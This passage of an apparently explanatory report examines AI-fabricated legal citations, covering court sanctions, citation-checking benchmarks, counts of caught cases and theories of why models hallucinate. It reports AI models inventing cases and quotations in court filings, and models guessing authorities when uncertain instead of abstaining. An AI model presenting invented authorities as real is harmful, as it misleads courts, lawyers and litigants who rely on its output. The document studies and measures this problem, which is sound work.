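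In all three cases the losing side found the errors, since it had the most reason to read the ruling closely. A party that can't afford to appeal, or has no lawyer to notice the problem, may remain bound by the order.

### Looking citations up automatically

The simplest automated check looks up each citation, as a careful opponent does first. Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, runs CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes two CourtListener lookup tools. One takes a single citation and opens the cited case. The other lets developers check every citation in a brief at once against more than 18 million in the database, and flags any it can't find.

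A lookup does not catch misdescribed cases or show whether a later court has overturned a decision. Hicks notes that checking for that requires a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated earlier decisions. Free Law Project is still building a free one.

A missing record is also weak evidence of fabrication. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots. CourtListener had no match for 2,854 of them, or about 10%, mostly because those citations used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. At that rate, if a brief has 100 citations and one is invented, treating every unmatched citation as fake would flag about ten real citations along with the invented one.

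Some lawyers have asked other AI tools to check their citations. That failed in *Noland*, and in another case, according to Reason, a plaintiff's lawyer relied on Claude to repair a brief and it "just made up more stuff". Both examples are weak evidence about how a system built for the task would perform, with a database to search and instructions to verify each citation.

### The LePhantomCite benchmark

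Liu and colleagues tested systems of that kind. Their benchmark, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 short texts containing 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are faulty. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from the 2012–2021 briefs, and the researchers planted faults in half of these. The other 300, taken from an earlier study, are statements by language models about what a real case held. The researchers checked these by hand and found errors in all but 42.

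The researchers asked five models to read an excerpt and list every faulty passage. Each model did this once on its own and once as an agent that could take up to 30 steps, such as searching CourtListener or the web, opening an opinion, or searching its text. The agent kept a running record of which citations it had confirmed, rejected or not yet settled. The researchers also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, running Opus 4.8 with access to the web and CourtListener.

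They scored the systems on 390 texts, using three standard measures. *Recall* is the share of the planted or known faults that the system finds. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right. *F1* combines the two, and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-5, a model from August 2025, found 58.2% of the faults on its own and 84.4% as an agent, the highest recall of any system. Its F1 as an agent was only 55.0%, which implies that about 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Code found fewer of the faults (62.8%), but 76.1% of its flags were correct, which gave it the best F1 at 68.8%.

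Recall depended heavily on the type of fault:

| Type of fault | GPT-5 agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and reference do not match | 100% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 71.7% |
| Misdescribed content | 83.2% | 60.3% | 66.4% |

The agents struggled to find wrong page numbers largely because about a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which often appear only in commercial databases. A better model would not solve this without better access. GPT-5 also ran out of steps on 29.5% of the texts, sometimes because it repeated a search that had already failed. This is worrying because the texts had a median of only two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000.

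The perfect scores for nonexistent cases are less impressive than they look, because the researchers made these citations by inserting reporters that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th". Chatbots usually invent cases in real reporters, as ChatGPT did when it placed *Varghese* in the Federal Reporter. Such a citation often leads to a different case, which makes it similar to the benchmark's mismatches, and GPT-5 also caught all of those.

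An invented case with a Westlaw number is more likely to escape detection. The researchers altered only citations that CourtListener could resolve, so all 132 citations in the test that were missing from the database were genuine, and a system lost nothing by not flagging them. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 by other means, such as finding opinions that cited the same reference, but left 33 undecided. Because none of those 33 were fake, the benchmark doesn't show whether leaving such citations undecided is a strength or a weakness.

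The test's misquotations are probably harder to catch than real ones. The researchers replaced one or two words with synonyms, whereas the *Prososki* brief contained whole sentences that no Nebraska court seems to have written, which a text search would expose immediately.

### How many alarms would be false?

About a quarter of the benchmark's citations are faulty, far more than anyone should expect in an ordinary brief. Precision depends on how common faults are, because a system that wrongly flags a fixed share of sound citations will raise more false alarms when more of the citations are sound.

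The benchmark's unit is the flagged passage, such as a reference, a quotation or a stated holding, and not the whole filing. For every 100 faults, GPT-5's scores imply about 84 correct flags and 122 wrong ones. The benchmark has about 306 sound citations for every 100 faulty ones, so GPT-5 raised roughly 40 false alarms per 100 sound citations. If both rates stay the same and *s* is the share of citations that are faulty, then

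precision = 0.844*s* ÷ (0.844*s* + 0.40(1 − *s*))

The same calculation for Claude Code gives about 6.4 false alarms per 100 sound citations.

| Share of citations that are faulty | GPT-5: flags that are right | Claude Code: flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6%, as in the benchmark | 41% | 76% |
| 10% | 19% | 52% |
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% |

In a brief with 100 citations and one fault, GPT-5 would raise about 40 false alarms and would probably find the fault. Claude Code would raise about six and would miss the fault more than a third of the time. A clerk might well prefer Claude Code, while a lawyer checking their own brief before filing might accept GPT-5's false alarms.

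These estimates are rough because they assume that every false alarm concerns a sound citation and that whole briefs resemble the excerpts. They also combine all types of fault, because the systems did not label their flags by type and Liu and colleagues could not calculate precision for each. Flags for nonexistent cases may be much more reliable than flags for misdescribed ones. Both models are now some way behind the best available, so current checkers are probably better than the table suggests. Still, a low rate of fabrication will lower the precision of any checker that sometimes flags good citations.

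False alarms do the least harm when someone reads the flagged passage before acting on the flag. If a court treated a flag as proof, most of the people it accused would have cited real cases, at least in the bottom rows of the table.

### Does the case support the claim?

The most troublesome citations are to real cases that do not support the point. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether models could recognise these citations when given the full opinion, so that the models did not have to find it. Their benchmark, PARCEL, uses 85 decisions of New York's highest court from 2024 and 2025 and has 3,396 short claims written like those lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)".

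The opinion supports a quarter of the claims. Half contradict it, for example by reversing the outcome or attributing the majority's view to a dissenting judge. The remaining quarter add details the opinion neither supports nor contradicts, such as the length of a criminal sentence it never mentions. Seven models sorted the claims into these groups, and six were right at least 90% of the time. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 97%.

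That is much better than the LePhantomCite results, which suggests that finding the right opinion is a large part of the difficulty. But the tests differ in other ways, and PARCEL may overstate the ability of its top scorer, Gemini 3 Flash. Demir and Canbaz used that model to extract examples from real briefs and apparently also to write the claims, so it may have had an advantage in recognising its own alterations.

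The models' most common mistake was accepting claims that the opinion didn't address. On average, they accepted 15.4% of these as supported, compared with 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, accepted nearly half of the unaddressed claims. The hardest claims to classify were what Demir and Canbaz call phantom citations, where the claim brings in a relevant precedent that the opinion never cites. The seven models classified only 72% of them correctly on average, although Gemini 3 Flash got 95% right.

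It makes sense that a claim the opinion never addresses is harder to catch than one it contradicts. A model can point to the sentence that contradicts a claim, but it has to read the whole opinion to be sure that nothing supports one. The models also seem to have filled gaps from their general legal knowledge. One opinion referred to a violation of a section of New York's traffic law, and several models accepted a claim that the case involved leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was hurt. The section covers that offense, but the opinion doesn't say so. Demir and Canbaz count this as an error. Many lawyers would call the claim a fair description, so the strict scoring probably overstates the danger a little.

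The models' errors did not overlap much. At least three of the seven failed on 290 claims, but all seven failed on only eight. Running several different models over a brief and looking at where they disagree would therefore catch more than relying on any one of them, but a person would have more passages to read.

### How courts decide that AI was the source

Finding that a case does not exist does not establish who or what invented it. The easiest evidence is an admission, preferably with the chat history, as in *Mata*. Without an admission, a court has to infer the source from the errors and from how well the lawyer's explanation fits them.

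An invented case does not by itself prove that AI was used. Liu and colleagues found a federal court in Puerto Rico discussing a made-up citation in 2009. A misspelt name or a wrong digit is weak evidence of AI, because briefs written before chatbots contain such slips too. A nonexistent case with a plausible reference and a quotation that suits the argument is much stronger evidence, since few people would take the trouble to invent one and risk their licence. The Georgia Court of Appeals reasoned similarly in *Shahid*, taking the irregularities in the lawyer's filings as a sign that generative AI had drafted them.

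In *Prososki*, the husband's lawyer denied using AI and blamed hurried copying from Westlaw, a cracked computer screen and filing the wrong draft. The Nebraska Supreme Court wrote that careless copying could explain a handful of references that were slightly off, but not quotations that appear nowhere in Nebraska law or cases that seem to be made up entirely. It also found the story about the wrong draft not credible. The court struck the brief, dismissed the appeal and referred the lawyer for discipline.

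The court did not decide whether AI had written the brief, and said that its analysis would be the same either way. VinciWorks' *When AI lies* reports that the lawyer later admitted using generative AI in preparing the filing and called his lack of candour a "grave error of judgment". The pattern of errors had therefore been more reliable evidence of AI use than the lawyer's word. The court suspended him indefinitely. In November 2026, Ohio's Supreme Court also indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for misconduct that included dishonesty about four AI-invented cases, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

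The same Nebraska court faced a less certain case on December 4, 2026. In *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal, the defence brief cited two cases that do not exist. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the lawyer admitted this, and also admitted that she had not checked enough and could not explain how the cases got there. But she said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that section. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred her for discipline. It did not decide how the fake cases got into the brief.

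Two invented cases are weaker evidence of AI use than the long list in *Prososki*, but AI still seems the most likely source. The denial doesn't rule it out, because a lawyer could truthfully say that no AI wrote a passage if she had found the cases in an AI-generated search summary or copied them from someone else's AI-assisted draft. There is no evidence that either happened here, so a careful record of the case would leave the source blank.

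Axis Intelligence, which publishes a list of AI failures, included *Smith* among 48 supposedly documented incidents and named generative AI as the system involved, although its entry also reported the lawyer's denial. Newsroom America points out that the tracker's own rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin. Anyone who counts such cases risks either missing some that AI caused or including some that it didn't. A list limited to proven AI use would have left out *Prososki* if it relied on the court's opinion alone, while a list of every invented case includes *Smith*, whatever caused it.

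## How common are fabricated citations in court filings?

Nobody knows what share of court filings contain a fabricated citation, either among all filings or among those written with AI. A judge deciding how much to check needs the first base rate, while anyone studying the models needs the second. Researchers instead have a list of caught cases, in which a court found or implied in a recorded decision that a party relied on AI-fabricated material, and some estimates of how many filings AI helped to write.

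### Charlotin's database

Counts of caught cases usually come from the database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started in April 2025. Demir reports in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) that the database had 2,203 cases by October 2026, 1,264 of them from that year.

Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's allegation is not enough. He makes an exception for some rulings by judges who allegedly used AI, and describes including them as a judgment call. One is a Scottish employment ruling, *Peggie v. Fife Health*, that contained false quotations. The tribunal denied that AI was responsible and blamed correspondence between the judge and a colleague.

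Under this rule, an invented case stays off the list if nobody noticed it, the parties settled before a ruling, or the judge ignored it. But the list also includes real authorities cited for something they do not support, which appear in 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%). Many of those matters also involve invented cases, so subtracting 933 from the total would not give the number with fabricated citations. Lawyers misdescribed cases long before chatbots, so a misdescription is weaker evidence about AI than an invented case.

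The database's total is an approximate count of decisions, and is little help in determining how many false citations there were or which models wrote them. When the database listed 979 cases, at least 50 were decisions dated between December 3 and 15, 2025. Eight of these record false quotations or misdescribed authorities but no invented case, and 46 list the AI tool only as "implied" or "unidentified". One Florida case, *Russell v. Mells*, appears twice.

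### Why the count keeps growing

The list has grown very quickly. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, apparently from around the end of 2025, lists 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports more than 1,200 by April 2026, and that Charlotin had recently seen ten cases from ten courts in one day. Six months later the total had nearly doubled again.

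More fabrication is probably part of the reason. More people use AI to write filings, and Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document than older ones did, so each document has more chances to contain a false one.

But people are also looking harder for fabricated citations. Before *Mata*, a lawyer who couldn't find a case cited by an opponent might have assumed a typing error. Now that lawyer suspects AI, has software to help check, and may lose a claim for fees if they miss a fabrication. Judges who once ignored a bad citation may now write a paragraph about it, which adds the case to the list.

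More people also report cases to Charlotin, who invites submissions, as his database becomes better known. The barrister Matthew Lee, who keeps a similar list for the UK, knew of only two or three cases there in February 2025. By October 2026, his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100. It is impossible to tell how much of that increase came from Lee's growing efforts to find cases.

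Late discoveries also distort the trend. The October 2026 list has 939 decisions from before 2026, over 200 more than the entire list had around the end of 2025. Some of the additional decisions may date from the last weeks of 2025, but Charlotin probably found many of them months after the courts issued them. If so, any count will understate the number of decisions in the most recent months.

The daily rate is steadier than the totals suggest. The 1,264 decisions from 2026 average a little over four a day, and the 50 from early December 2025 average a little under four. Both figures will rise as more decisions from those periods are found, and two weeks in December may not have been typical. Still, the rate seems to have been high by the end of 2025, and the total will keep reaching new highs even if the rate stays the same.

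Reporting could also fall while fabrication rises. If invented cases become routine, judges may go back to ignoring them.

### One in 41,000

In a LexBlog article, Clio, which sells legal AI software, gives a reassuring figure of one documented hallucination per 41,000 US cases, or about 0.002%. Clio divided about 955 US cases on Charlotin's list by the roughly 40 million US cases filed since January 2023 that appear in Docket Alarm, a database of court records.

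The arithmetic is right, and the article rightly notes that the numerator includes only fabrications that someone caught and that the denominator includes cases in which nobody used AI. But the denominator also starts in January 2023, when hardly anyone was using chatbots for legal work, while most of the caught cases date from 2025 or later. It also includes an enormous number of cases in which nobody had any reason to cite a precedent.

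State courts are the main source of these. They took in 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, up from the previous year because of contract disputes, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Many state cases are debt collection suits, which companies often expect to win by default. If the debtor never responds, there is no legal argument and usually no opinion for Charlotin to find.

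Charlotin's list reflects this imbalance. Of the 50 entries from early December 2025, 38 are from the US, and at least 28 of those are from federal courts. Yet state and municipal courts hear over 90% of civil litigation (Shah and Levy, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, 2026). Federal filings may contain more fabrications, since they tend to involve more legal argument. But most of the gap is more likely due to federal judges writing more opinions and publishing them where people can search them.

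The result is very different for federal courts alone. Twenty-eight decisions in 13 days would be about 790 in a year. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, counted an average of 37,765 new federal civil cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release, excluding prisoner petitions, or about 151,000 a year. That is about one case with fabricated citations caught for every 190 new cases, or 0.5%.

This is a rough estimate from a short period. A few of the 28 are appeals, bankruptcies or apparently criminal matters, which the denominator excludes, and the courts were ruling on cases that began months or years earlier. But even if the estimate is double the true rate, the federal rate is still about a hundred times the rate in LexBlog's article. The "one in 41,000" figure mostly reflects how rarely an ordinary American lawsuit produces a searchable opinion about citations.

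### How many filings involve AI?

To calculate the share of AI-assisted filings that contain a fabrication, we need to know how many filings were AI-assisted. Researchers have tried to estimate that number by looking for signs of AI in the text.

Shah and Levy sampled 200 federal civil complaints for each year from 2019 to 2026, choosing each by picking a random day and then a random case from that day. They ran the complaints through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, and flagged any that it gave a positive probability of being written by AI. They flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, two of the 200 from 2023, seven from 2024, 21 from 2025 and 36 (18%) from early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, sampling error alone means the 2026 figure could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%.

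The sample came from a public archive where users of a browser extension upload court documents. Those users are mostly lawyers, journalists and researchers, so the archive underrepresents cases filed by people without lawyers. If they use AI more than lawyers do, as Shah and Levy suspect, the true rate is higher.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark used to support Pangram's accuracy contained no legal text. It also says that detectors tend to wrongly flag non-native English writers and miss paraphrased AI text. The near-zero result for 2019–2022 addresses much of the worry about false alarms, because those were real federal complaints, but it does not show how much AI text Pangram missed. Georgetown Law also argues that debt and weaker federal enforcement could explain why more people are suing without lawyers. That is a fair objection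 to attributing the rise in lawsuits to AI, but it has little bearing on how many complaints AI helped to write.

Cohen-Sasson studied only self-represented plaintiffs, using 12,842 civil rights and "other statutory" complaints from fiscal years 2018 to 2025. Each complaint received a score for three features associated with AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints scored highly even before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted that baseline. That left an increase equal to 13.9% of the complaints plaintiffs wrote freely and 4.3% of those on court forms, which have less room for AI prose. The 13.9% became 15.4% with a looser threshold and 10.3% with a stricter one.

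The flagged complaints also had more legal citations, with a median of 6.0 per 1,000 words compared with 4.4 in other recent complaints. This count includes references to cases, statutes and regulations, and doesn't distinguish real ones from fabricated ones. The difference suggests that AI-assisted filings give a reader more citations to check.

The highest estimates of AI drafting come from state courts. In November 2026, Stanford researchers published *Detection Objection*, a study of complaints in four state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that the share of complaints with signs of AI drafting in Santa Clara County, California, rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar figure for San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases. Among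 Santa Clara complaints from people without lawyers, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to a brief summary in Cedar News' *More people use AI in court filings, new research from Stanford shows* (2026).

The same study gives a good reason to distrust such numbers. When the researchers ran one detector on the same batch of Santa Clara complaints from 2026, it flagged 10% of them under some settings and 98% under others. Legal prose is full of standard phrases, which give a detector less evidence than ordinary writing does, so the result depends heavily on the settings.

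The Stanford researchers needed filings that AI had almost certainly helped to write so that they could choose the settings less arbitrarily. They took these filings from Charlotin's database and added controls to make a benchmark called PhantomDocket. Their method, ScoreMix, estimates how many new filings are more similar to the ones with fabricated citations than to filings from before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI calls the estimates conservative. That seems right, because people who file invented cases probably edit the AI's text less than most, so a careful lawyer's AI-assisted complaint may look more like the older filings.

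All three studies are of limited use here because they examine complaints, which mostly set out facts and claims. Case law usually comes later, in motions and briefs. Detecting AI prose can also miss legal research done with AI. Someone who asks a chatbot for cases but writes the argument themselves may cite a case that does not exist and leave no trace of AI style.

### From filings to caught cases

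Several things have to happen before a fabrication appears on Charlotin's list. The expected number of caught cases, *C*, is a product:

*C* = *N* × *a* × *f* × *u* × *d* × *r* × *l*

Each term after *N* is the probability of a step, given that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Term | Meaning | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Number of filings | Good counts of federal cases, rougher ones for state cases and individual filings |
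| *a* | The filer used AI to write it | Roughly 10% to 35% of recent complaints in most estimates |
| *f* | The AI produced at least one fabricated citation | Only tests by researchers |
| *u* | The filer left it in | Unknown |
| *d* | The opponent or court noticed | Unknown |
| *r* | The court recorded it in a decision | Unknown |
| *l* | The list's keeper found the decision | Unknown, but possible to estimate |

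The base rate is *a* × *f* × *u* for all filings and *f* × *u* for AI-assisted filings. Charlotin's count doesn't measure either rate, because it also depends on *d*, *r* and *l*, which concern opponents, judges and Charlotin himself.

Growth in the number of caught cases can also be misleading. The number doubles if four of the terms in the product each rise by 19%, even if the model's own rate of fabrication, *f*, stays the same.

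The federal estimate illustrates how much depends on the unknown terms. Suppose that one federal case in 190 ends up on the list, and that all the listed cases are AI-assisted. The table shows what share of AI-assisted cases would then contain a fabrication, depending on how many fabrications reach the list.

| Share of cases with fabrications that reach the list (*d* × *r* × *l*) | If 18% of cases are AI-assisted | If 35% are |
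|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 3% |
| 25% | 12% | 6% |
| 10% | 29% | 15% |

These numbers count each case as one filing, although a case can have dozens, and they apply estimates of AI use in complaints to everything filed later. They are useful mainly for showing how widely the results vary. Different reasonable guesses about how often people notice and report fabrications change the result fivefold, and uncertainty about AI use roughly doubles that range.

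### Ten unchecked citations

The term *f* depends on how often the model gets a citation wrong and how many citations it writes. If each citation has a probability *p* of being fabricated, and the errors are independent, the chance that a filing with *n* citations has at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A small error rate per citation adds up over a whole brief. In a test described in the next section, Liu and colleagues found error rates of 1.23% for the best of eight ChatGPT models and 6.57% for the newest. At the lower rate, the chance of at least one error in ten citations is 1 − 0.9877^10, or about 12%. At the higher rate, it is 1 − 0.9343^10, or about 49%. With 30 citations, the chances are about 31% and 87%.

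The calculation assumes, probably wrongly, that nobody checks the citations and that every citation is equally likely to be fabricated. Citations to famous cases are less risky than those to obscure ones, and a filer who looks up each citation should find most of the fabricated ones. If checking removes 90% of fabricated citations, the 49% falls to about 6%.

The independence assumption probably makes the 49% estimate too high. A model may invent several citations in a row on a narrow question where it lacks cases, and none in an area it knows. In the most extreme case, some briefs would contain only fabricated citations and the rest would contain none. The share of briefs with any fabricated citations would then be 6.57%, with the same number of false citations overall. The true share is presumably between 6.57% and 49%.

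Other assumptions could have the opposite effect. Liu and colleagues counted only citations to nonexistent cases and mismatches between name and reference, so misquotations and misdescribed holdings would add to their count. Their prompts imitated filings that had already got people into trouble, so the prompts may be harder than typical requests. The newest model they tested, GPT-5.1, dates from 2025, so neither rate necessarily applies to the systems lawyers use now.

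Putting this result into the chain shows why a count of caught cases is such weak evidence about the models. Suppose AI helps with 18% of federal cases and a quarter of fabrications reach the list. A model with the lower error rate would then produce about as many caught cases as federal courts seem to have if its users checked nothing. A model with the higher error rate makes more than five times as many errors per citation, but it would produce about the same number of caught cases if its users corrected three-quarters of the affected filings.

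### What the shares on the list mean

In October 2025 the Stanford policy fellow Riana Pfefferkorn used Charlotin's database to find out which lawyers get caught. Her *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 US cases from June 2023 to early October 2025, involving 129 firms or government offices. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms with two to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers.

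Judging whether small firms are more careless requires knowing their share of all lawyers' filings, which Pfefferkorn's sample does not show. If firms with up to 25 lawyers submit 90% of those filings, they appear on the list as often as expected. If they submit 60%, each of their filings is six times as likely to appear as one from a larger firm.

Even with that denominator, the comparison would measure the risk of being caught. A large firm may be better at finding and correcting its own mistakes before a judge rules. Small firms' opponents may also check citations more or less than large firms' opponents do.

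The figures for AI tools have the same problem. Some version of ChatGPT was involved in 18 of the 34 cases where a tool was named, followed by Westlaw's AI tools with six and Claude with five. ChatGPT is overrepresented among those cases only if lawyers used it for less than about half of their AI-assisted work. In addition, no tool was named in 80 of the 114 cases, so ChatGPT could have been involved in anywhere from 16% to 86% of the total. Lawyers who name a tool may also differ from those who don't, since a lawyer who relied on an expensive legal product has more reason to mention it as an excuse.

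Pfefferkorn's comparison of plaintiffs and defendants is more informative. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 64 cases and defendants' lawyers in 35. Nearly every lawsuit has both sides, so the two counts can be roughly compared. The difference could still come from the kinds of firms that represent plaintiffs, or from how often each side has a lawyer.

Self-represented plaintiffs brought about 20% of federal civil cases in the most recent year of the data, according to Cohen-Sasson. Of the 28 federal decisions from early December 2025, 20 involved a self-represented litigant. A self-represented case was therefore very roughly ten times as likely to appear on the list as one brought by a lawyer, though the sample is small and a few of the 20 litigants were defendants.

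A gap that large probably reflects a real difference in how many fabrications each group files. People without lawyers may use AI more, have less access to databases for checking citations, or use free models, so the gap doesn't show that chatbots give them worse answers. Their fabrications are probably also easier to catch, because they usually face a lawyer with a Westlaw subscription and judges already give their filings extra attention. Lee attributes 64% of the UK entries to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers, and rightly warns that these shares don't show which group makes errors at a higher rate.

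### What two lists could estimate

One unknown in the chain, the share of decisions that a list's keeper finds, could be estimated with a method from biology. To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some more. If half of the second catch have marks, then the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. This is called capture-recapture. With *A* items on one list, *B* on another and *M* on both, the estimated total is

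*A* × *B* ÷ *M*

Suppose one researcher has a list of 200 decisions about fabricated citations, another has 150, and 100 are on both lists. The estimated total is 200 × 150 ÷ 100 = 300 decisions. Together, the lists contain 250 different decisions, so about 50 are missing from both.

The method works only if appearing on one list does not make a decision more likely to appear on the other. Some existing lists clearly don't meet this condition. Liu and colleagues merged their own cases with Charlotin's, and Charlotin credits several of his entries to other collectors, including the law professor Eugene Volokh. Lists are also likely to share the famous cases, and they may all miss an obscure warning in a footnote. Both effects make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

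A more independent list would help. Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* tags 194 US entries as court-imposed consequences for lawyers or law firms and 154 as consequences for parties. Someone could match these against Charlotin's American cases by name and docket number, after removing duplicates, applying one inclusion rule to both lists and restricting them to the same dates. Lee's list would need similar work, because it includes suspected and disputed cases that Charlotin's rule would mostly exclude.

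Even perfectly matching the two lists would only let us estimate how many decisions courts have written. A fabrication that nobody noticed can't be on either list, so we can't use the overlap to estimate how many there are. The same is true of fabrications that ended up in court orders without anyone objecting.

Capture-recapture could better estimate the number of uncounted fabrications if it used two independent checks of the same filings. For example, researchers could have a human and an automated tool check the same batch of briefs, then compare what each found. The estimate would still leave out fabrications that are hard for both to find, but it would no longer depend on a judge having written about them.

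### The audit that would settle it

A random audit would measure the base rate directly. Researchers would randomly sample motions and briefs from all those filed in a given period, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and check every citation. They would need a commercial database and people to read the cited opinions. The checkers should not know who filed each document or whether it looked AI-written. A matching sample from before 2022 would show how often people make the same errors without AI.

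If 1% of filings contain a fabricated citation, the audit would need a simple random sample of only about 1,500 filings to measure that rate to within half a percentage point. But the sample would include only about 15 bad filings, too few to compare tools, courts or types of error. Sampling more heavily from self-represented litigants, and adjusting for that afterwards, would find more of them. An automated checker could screen the filings first, provided that people also checked a random portion of what it cleared.

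The researchers could then follow each bad filing through its case to see whether the opponent objected, whether the judge noticed and whether a decision mentioned it. That would fill in most of the unknown terms in the chain and show how much of the growth in Charlotin's list comes from better detection. To get a rate for AI-assisted filings, they would also need to know who had used AI. It would be better to ask filers in confidence than to use detectors, because detectors' results depend heavily on their settings.

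Nobody appears to have published an audit that checks a random sample of filings for fabricated citations. Shah and Levy had a random sample of real filings, but they used it to look for AI text and left fabricated citations to future work. Cohen-Sasson counted the citations in complaints, and the Stanford researchers measured how closely complaints resembled filings with known hallucinations.

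## Are the models simply unable to do better?

To measure how often models invent authorities, researchers give them legal questions or drafting tasks and look up everything they cite. Counts of caught cases can't show this rate. Some of the results are consistent with a limit on what the models can do. Models get precedents wrong far more often than statutes, and most current models answer legal questions better when they can search for the law. But fabrication has not fallen steadily as models improved, and models often guess when they could have abstained.

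### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and colleagues make the best theoretical argument for a capability limit. They start from the idea that writing true statements is harder than recognising them, and they build on a proof in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023).

After its first stage of training, a model assigns a probability to every passage it could write. That makes it possible to use the model as a crude test of truth: accept a statement if the model gives it more than some minimum probability, and reject it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues imagine applying this test to a mixture of true statements and plausible false ones, half of each. They prove that

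error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − *V*/*E* − *δ*

Here *V* is the number of valid answers to a question, *E* is the number of plausible wrong answers, and *δ* measures a form of miscalibration that this stage of training tends to remove. For a birthday, *V* is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and *E* is 364, so *V*/*E* is about 0.005. The ratio should be even smaller for a case reference, because a volume number and a page number of up to three digits each allow nearly a million combinations.

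A model judges spelling well because spelling follows patterns, so the formula allows few spelling errors. A case's volume and page numbers follow no pattern, so a model that never saw them can do little better than guess whether a proposed reference is correct, and it will be wrong about half the time. The formula can then put its error rate when writing references close to 100%.

To estimate how much a model's training text leaves out, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 are of species recorded only once, about a fifth of future sightings should be of species not yet recorded. Likewise, facts that occur once in the training text indicate how many similar facts it left out.

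This argument applies less neatly to case law than to birthdays. In the journal version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that references to books and articles should rarely occur only once, since authors and publishers repeat them in many places. Yet models often invent them. The researchers suggest this is probably because a neural network stores such details less reliably than a database built from the same text would.

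The same probably goes for published court opinions, which later opinions cite and several websites list. Poor storage and missing facts are both capability limits, but they produce different errors. In *Mata*, ChatGPT twice gave the right case name and volume number with the wrong reporter, which looks more like poor storage than like a case the model had never seen.

### Precedents and statutes

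If this account is right, models should do better on authorities that are few in number and appear in many documents. Sections of a major statute fit that description much better than individual precedents do.

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) found a large difference of this kind in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*. They gave three models 21 essay questions from the 2021 to 2023 exams. Each model answered every question three times: once with no help, once with sample questions and answers, and once with the samples and the text of the relevant statutes. A law graduate then checked every law and precedent in the 189 answers. The models got 295 of 441 mentions of precedents wrong (66.9%), but only 381 of 2,575 mentions of statutes (14.8%). Besides fabricated citations, these errors include real authorities whose quoted content contradicted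 the source.

Giving the models the statutes also helped, since they had less need to reconstruct the law. Compared with sample answers alone, it cut the share of wrong mentions from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus, from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3, and from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o.

The comparison between models is harder to explain by lack of knowledge. The following figures combine the three ways of asking:

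| Model | Authorities mentioned per answer | Share wrong | Average exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 11.0% | 16.9 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 12.7 | 11.5% | 29.9 |
| o3 | 28.7 | 29.8% | 29.9 |

OpenAI trained o3, released in April 2025, to reason through a problem before answering. It scored much better than GPT-4o, but the share of authorities it got wrong was nearly three times as high. It also cited more law correctly, with about 20 accurate mentions per answer compared with GPT-4o's six. The higher error rate therefore seems to come from o3 citing law more readily when it was uncertain, rather than from weaker legal knowledge. However, o3 may also have mentioned more precedents, which are harder to get right.

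Claude 3 Opus changed in a similar way after seeing the sample answers. It mentioned twice as many authorities as it had without them, and the share it got wrong rose from 14.6% to 17.6%. Its knowledge was the same both times, but it presumably picked up from the samples that a good exam answer cites a lot of law. All three models are now old, and none of their answers earned the top grade, so the error rates are a poor guide to current models. The gap between precedents and statutes is more likely to have lasted, because it comes from how the two kinds of authority appear in text.

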